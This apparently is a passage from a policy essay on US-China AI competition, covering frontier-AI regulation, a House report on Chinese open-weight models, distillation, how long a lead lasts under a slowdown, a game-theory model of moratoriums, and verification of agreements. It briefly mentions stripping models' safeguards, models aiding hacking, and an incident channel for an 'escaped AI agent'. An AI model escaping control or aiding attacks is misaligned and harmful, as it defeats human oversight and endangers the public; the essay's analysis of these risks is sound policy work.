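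A country that publishes more safety papers does not necessarily have safer models. Both DeepSeek and Anthropic can read a Chinese university's paper on jailbreaks, and neither has to apply it.

### What the law requires

The table lists the main rules that apply to developers of frontier models at the end of 2026.

| Place | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| China | Register algorithms, pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, label AI-generated content, keep records of training data and refuse prohibited requests | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension, removal from app stores, criminal charges |
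| European Union | For models that pose systemic risk: test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of critical incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
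| New York | Similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident | Fines |
| Illinois | Independent audits | State law |
| United States, federal | The September accord's internal controls and outside audits | None, because the accord is voluntary |
| Britain | No duties specific to frontier models; UK AISI tests them by agreement with developers | General laws, such as those on data protection and online safety |

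China's rules are the most demanding before a public launch, but they mostly concern content, data and registration. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks or specifies how companies should assess them. Companies follow many of China's voluntary standards because regulators use them to judge compliance with the law. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China, but not a company's internal research or an American firm that runs a Chinese model on its own servers.

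The European Union's rules deal most directly with severe risks, yet its leading developer came last in the index. This is less surprising given that the rules apply to any company that sells in Europe. The Future of Life Institute notes that American developers published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. European law may therefore have improved safety practice more at American developers than at the EU's leading one.

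Countries with strict rules don't always develop AI slowly. China requires an assessment before launch, yet its best companies are improving their models about as fast as OpenAI. Britain has no law specific to frontier AI, and it has no frontier developer unless DeepMind counts as British.

### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and China committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its fifth finding is that the risks grow as these models become more capable, and that they can differ in behaviour and security in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. The committees' two Republican chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive uses in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

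The evidence supports the claim about capability. K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and neither model's safeguards stopped it from working on exploits. The chairmen's foreword says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

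The claim about hidden differences is harder to judge. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report "a bit handwavy" on specific risks and points out that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect. A model that passes ordinary tests may therefore still have hidden faults, but this doesn't show that Chinese models have more of them than American ones. To show that, investigators would need to find such faults in Chinese models and search American models just as hard.

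Companies can also take precautions that would help against a faulty model from any country. DoorDash, a food delivery company that uses Chinese models, told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks the model files and relies on several overlapping protections.

Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the inquiry began in April. The report has an annex about Z.ai and the Chinese military's cyber force. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai and Alibaba have publicly denied American allegations of military ties.

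### Is speed to blame?

Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports the committees' concern that developers who catch up through distillation copy an American model's abilities without its protections. This could happen if a developer collects only the questions the American model answered, because its own model would then see few examples of refusal. The American company's classifiers would not carry over either. But a developer can add refusals later, and GLM-5.2's results on openly malicious requests show that a follower's model can learn them.

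Other differences between the countries could produce the same results even if speed had no effect.

Most leading Chinese models, unlike most leading American ones, are open-weight. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards no matter how slowly its developers worked. To isolate the effect of openness, evaluators could compare open models from both countries, or compare one company's open models with its closed ones.

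A less capable model may be easier to trick because it is worse at recognising an attack, while a more capable one can do more damage if the attack succeeds. DeepSeek's 2025 models differed from GPT-5 in both ability and country of origin, and comparing models of similar ability would help separate the two effects. CAISI's safeguard tests did include Opus 4.6, which is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2.

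**The evaluator's national interest.** The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called CAISI's DeepSeek results an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" when they were released, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) used the same phrase. According to NIST, CAISI's tasks include helping to secure American leadership in AI. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. A government can reasonably measure this, but it has little to do with accidents or cyber attacks.

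CAISI's findings may still be right even though it has a stake in the results. It published GLM-5.2's good results as well as its bad ones, and British evaluators shared the work on K3. Researchers anywhere can also download the Chinese models and repeat many of the tests, but hardly anyone outside the companies and government institutes can test American models with their safeguards switched off.

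### Too few countries for a correlation

The index covers developers from only three countries, or four with Britain, which is too few to establish whether faster countries are less safe, even if speed and safety were measured perfectly. If the two were unrelated, there would still be a one-in-six chance that three countries ranked in exactly opposite order on speed and safety. To meet the usual standard of statistical significance, a correlation would have to be stronger than 0.997 with three countries, but only 0.63 with ten, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

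The countries differ in openness, capability, law and how much their companies disclose, as well as in speed. With three countries and five possible causes, many explanations would fit the data equally well. Comparing the nine companies instead gives more data points, but companies in the same country share laws, investors and access to chips, so they aren't nine independent tests of how national speed affects safety.

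Following one company over time avoids many of these problems, because its country and much of its culture stay the same. Of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested in 2025, V3.1 was the newest and most capable, but the older R1-0528 was the most secure. To find out whether haste explains V3.1's weaker security, researchers would need to know how long DeepSeek spent testing each model, then compare the same figures across many releases and companies.

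## Whether one country slowing down would reduce risk

Amodei wants democracies to slow AI development together, but by no more than their lead. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that if they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. The world would still get dangerous models, but from developers he trusts less. How far democracies can slow down depends on how long their lead lasts and on whether Chinese companies also slow down when American ones do.

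### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *k* of its full speed, while the follower carries on at full speed. Each month the follower gains 1 − *k* months of progress, so the lead lasts

*L*/(1 − *k*) months.

The table applies this to leads of four, eight and 14 months. The lags that Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025 ranged from four to 14 months.

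| Lead | Leader at three-quarters speed | Leader at half speed | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 14 months | 56 months | 28 months | 14 months |

A leader that slows down can delay its own progress by at most its lead, *L* months, before the follower catches up. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't increase the delay. With an eight-month lead, a leader at half speed makes eight months' worth of progress in 16 months, so its models end up eight months late. At three-quarters speed, it makes 24 months' worth of progress in 32 months and is again eight months late. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than the average measured lag of seven months.

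David Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

Test error is only one reason the right value of *L* is uncertain. The formula needs the time the follower would take to reach the leader's present level, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. Published lags are backward-looking, because a forward-looking gap has to be forecast. ChinaTalk's newsletter essay *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month lag to allow for unreleased models, since Chinese companies seem to release their models sooner than US companies do.

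"Full speed" may also differ between the countries. If the speed of American progress had doubled and China's had not, halving American speed would only bring it down to China's, and the United States would keep its lead indefinitely. METR found an acceleration of that size at one company, but evidence from one company is too little to rely on.

### A follower that depends on the leader

The formula assumes that Chinese companies would advance just as fast without American ones. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* instead compares China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk's term is "drafting", which in cycling means riding behind someone else to save effort. Distillation is one form of drafting. Chinese companies can also adopt methods that American ones have already proved, and buy training data and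 practice tasks a few months later at a much lower price.

Followers can even take their goals from the leader. A source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

Suppose a share *d* of the follower's speed comes from the leader's progress. When the leader slows to *k*, the follower slows to 1 − *d*(1 − *k*), and the lead lasts

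*L*/((1 − *k*)(1 − *d*)) months.

If *d* is one half, a country with an eight-month lead that slows to half speed stays ahead for 32 months instead of 16. If *d* is 1, as for the water-skier, the follower never catches up.

ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both rely on an estimate by the Institute for Progress. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which by past trends should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead in half, to 6.5 months. If Chinese models always stay halfway between the level China's own chips would support and the American frontier, then any American slowdown would slow China by half as much. If the United States went at half speed, China would take 26 months to catch up, and American progress would by then have been delayed by 13 months.

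Thirteen months is also the lead the United States would have if nobody could distil its models. On these assumptions, stopping distillation would not let it slow down for any longer. The measured lead would eventually double to 13 months, but Chinese companies would no longer slow when American ones did, so if American companies went at half speed, the lead would still run out after 26 months. Stopping distillation would also make Chinese models weaker in the meantime, and so less useful to attackers. Several people in Washington told Qian that such measures would make the United States more comfortable with a slower pace, but this arithmetic gives little support to that view.

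### Two ways to slow down

How much of its lead the leading country would lose by slowing down depends on how it slows down. ChinaTalk discusses limiting inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research, and waiting longer before release.

Limits on computing power may shorten the American lead less than they seem to. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by a little over three months. American companies could give up half their computing power and, without distillation, still be almost ten months ahead. This assumes that past trends continue and that the companies lose nothing else. A limit on automated research could shorten the lead more if that research is driving the recent acceleration.

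Longer waits before release would deprive Chinese developers of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk's example supposes that learning from American models saves China about six months, and that American companies hold each model back for six months longer. The real gap between the countries might then hardly change, even though the gap between their public models would shrink. Waiting would give testers and defenders time before the public got a model but, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, it would not slow the growth of capability. The developer could still use the model privately to build the next one.

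### How much China learns from American models

The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". The complaint is about how the developers got the data. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, such as by using false credentials or getting round a ban on users in certain countries.

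The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee went further in a November report. The committees say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms help by supplying training data. According to Yeni Şafak, the report describes proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and the American firms are data-labeling companies. The committees' chairmen want tougher measures against China. If the finding is right, it also suggests that China would slow down if America did.

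Beijing rejects the accusations and says many AI companies use distillation. Moonshot AI denied building Kimi K3 this way and credited its own innovations, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Military Times, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested.

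Good evidence shows that Chinese organisations collect the outputs of American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, over 151 million of them by Alibaba. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that institutions linked to the military widely use distillation. But the examples Reuters describes used GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which were far from the frontier, to train small specialised models. These examples show that the technique is common, but they are weak evidence of how fast China's best models would improve without it.

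Distillation's effect on the frontier is harder to measure. In one experiment, DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own most powerful model, but bringing a weak model closer to a strong one is easier than building one that rivals the frontier. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, which roughly matches the Institute for Progress's estimate.

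Kyle Chan told the House China committee in written testimony that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise. Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to emphasise theft, also lists talent among the reasons Chinese models are so close to American ones. This affects how to interpret the 6.5-month estimate, because if computing power predicts a 13-month lag and the real lag is about half that, distillation could explain the difference, but so could better use of scarce chips.

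ChinaTalk doubts the second explanation, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Still, an argument that Chinese companies probably can't be more efficient is weaker evidence than a measurement showing that they aren't.

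ByteDance may provide some evidence of how much distillation matters. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the use of other companies' models for distillation. He argued that copying could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let China overtake, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, and he acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. Falling behind is what one would expect if distillation matters a lot. But the ban may have had other motives, since The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Other companies also differ from ByteDance in ways besides their use of distillation.

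Both countries' Epoch scores stalled at about the same time in late 2025, but this is weak evidence about whether the follower depends on the leader. A dependent follower might have stalled some months after the leader, when it ran out of new models to learn from, but the similar timing could be a coincidence.

### What tighter defences have done

American companies are now running something close to the right experiment by trying to stop others from distilling their models. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting answers to train other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its own defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%.

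Developers can still get around some of these measures. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sellers pass on their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. In programming, the most useful information is still visible, because the customer's own computer carries out the model's edits and tests. In ChinaTalk's view, programming is where China has benefited most from foreign models, which fits with Kimi K3's strong results on tests with many agent tasks.

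A large fall in harvested data has not yet led to a measured change in the lag. Ahmed's figure of nine months is a forecast, and his report that Z.ai's releases have slipped is only weak evidence of an effect, since restrictions on rented chips tightened over the same period. If the lag grows over the next year, analysts will have to work out how much of the growth came from the fall in harvested data and how much from the chip restrictions.

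Cutting Chinese companies off could also backfire. A company that can't copy has more reason to build its own research methods, as ByteDance says it is doing, and could become a faster independent rival. Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may regret closing off access.

### How large a lead would be enough

In December 2026 Qian argued that no lead will feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from the policies they supported that they thought a larger lead was always better. When tests show China months behind, people point to its other supposed advantages and worry that the United States would give up its only advantage by slowing down. She considers this more a psychological problem than one of capability, so a better benchmark score would not solve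 it.

A government could answer Qian's argument by stating in advance how large a lead it needs before it will slow down. Suppose it wants six months for extra testing and three months in reserve in case of errors or hidden models. It would slow down when its lead, measured by a test chosen beforehand, exceeded nine months, and speed up again if the lead became too short. Refusing to name any number would strongly support Qian's argument.

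Her opponents also reasonably worry that a country can be far ahead on average but barely ahead in the field that matters most. The House committees' chairmen write that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in some areas critical to national security, particularly cyber security. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is some evidence for this, since it matched an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The lead would therefore have to be measured separately for hacking, and probably for biology too.

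### When stopping serves a country's own interest

The calculations so far take China's speed as given, but China's government also chooses how fast to go. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, uses game theory to examine when the US and Chinese governments would both choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. If a state that paused wins, there is none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C*. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

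*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost, *B* = 0.15/σ, because precautions slow a state down.

If the leader pauses, the follower also prefers to pause when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*P* − 1.

If the follower races, the leader still prefers to pause when

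*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

With σ at 0.2, these formulas and their counterparts for the other state give the results below.

| Case | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| States level, winner takes all (*W* = 1) | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16: both pause or both race, depending on trust | *C* above 2.16 |
| Leader has a 73% chance, winner takes all | *C* below 0.70 | 0.70 to 1.57: leader pauses, follower races | *C* above 1.57 |
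| Leader has a 73% chance, loser gets 30% of the prize (*W* = 0.7) | *C* below 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.80: leader pauses, follower races | *C* above 0.80 |

In the top two rows, defeat is worth 0, so a *C* of 1.57 means that catastrophe is about one and a half times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction sets *C* near 0 and races, while one that considers extinction much worse may stop, regardless of its rival's morals.

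Trust matters most when the two states are evenly matched. In the middle range of the top row, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause, but race if it expected the other to race. Agreement is harder when states are more confident about how to build superintelligence. Halving σ, which measures their uncertainty, roughly doubles the lowest cost at which two evenly matched states could agree, from 0.76 to 1.59.

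The middle row includes a case where the leader stops alone. Compared with a race, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to under 7%, because the more careful state now has a good chance of winning without any danger. But it also raises the follower's chance of winning from 27% to 44%. In this game, slowing down alone therefore makes an accident less likely but defeat more likely, and a government's view of that trade-off depends on how bad it thinks defeat would be.

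The game's assumptions favor moratoriums in some ways. A pause removes all danger, but one of the pausing states still wins the prize, which resembles extremely careful development more than a ban. Each state also chooses only once, whereas real governments could change course if they saw a rival cheat or an election approaching. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

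They argue that governments increasingly see a high cost in losing control, citing expert statements, new safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is better evidence of the public's *C* than of the *C* of the leaders who would decide. Xi has now mentioned loss of control, but Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests a *W* close to 1.

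### What an agreement would need

Two countries that both preferred to slow down would still need to check on each other. The game does not model this, although its authors accept that countries might not reach an agreement if they have no way to verify it.

Computing power is the easiest thing to observe. Training a frontier model takes many chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and satellites and power records can help reveal these sites. But outside observers can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' requests. To find out, inspectors would need access to the operators' records, and perhaps monitoring devices on the chips. They would also need help from countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent chips. A fixed limit on computing power, like the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would become outdated as methods improve.

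How much a country can gain by cheating depends on how quickly it is caught. If both countries have agreed to go at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed, it gains half a month for every month it avoids detection. Six months of cheating would gain it three months of progress. If China did this, the United States, which has a seven-month lead, would still be four months ahead. If the United States did it, China would fall from seven months behind to ten, so China has more reason to insist on fast inspections. During an intelligence explosion, when a month might bring a year's progress, even fast inspections could be too slow.

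The honest country also needs a threat that the other country expects it to carry out. It could threaten to return to full speed, or to cut off supplies of chips and access to models. China's dependence on American technology makes these threats more effective, which gives the United States another reason to be cautious about ending that dependence.

The same technology could serve as a reward. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar AI agreement might offer China licensed access to American models for medicine and industry in exchange for limits on frontier training. In the game, a bargain that leaves the loser with 30% of the prize roughly halves the cost at which both states stop, from 1.57 to 0.80. But an AI model that is good at designing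 drugs or writing software can also help an army, and nobody can take back what a rival has learned from it. Inspections can also miss violations, as they did when Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

The United States and China are at a much earlier stage. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November, and its outcome is unclear. The incident channel could keep one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, which would be useful even if neither ever agreed to slow down. A larger agreement is harder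 to reach because each government accuses the other of bad faith in their dispute over distillation.

### What would change minds

If Chinese progress falters while the new defences hold and the supply of chips stays steady, that would show that China depends on American models more than people who oppose an American slowdown assume, and they would have reason to reconsider. The case for one country slowing down would be weaker if Chinese companies cut off from American models kept gaining about 14 points a year, or released a major new method before any American company had it. The original formula would then apply, and America could slow down only by as much as its lead.

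Supporters of a mutual slowdown need a trial showing that inspections work. The two governments could start with one data centre each, where inspectors would try to detect a training run that the operator had hidden. If the inspectors repeatedly missed it, an agreement would rest on trust, which the game suggests is fragile between close rivals. If they found it within weeks, a country cheating at half speed could gain only days of progress, and opponents of an agreement would have to explain why a lead of several months wasn't enough to cover that.
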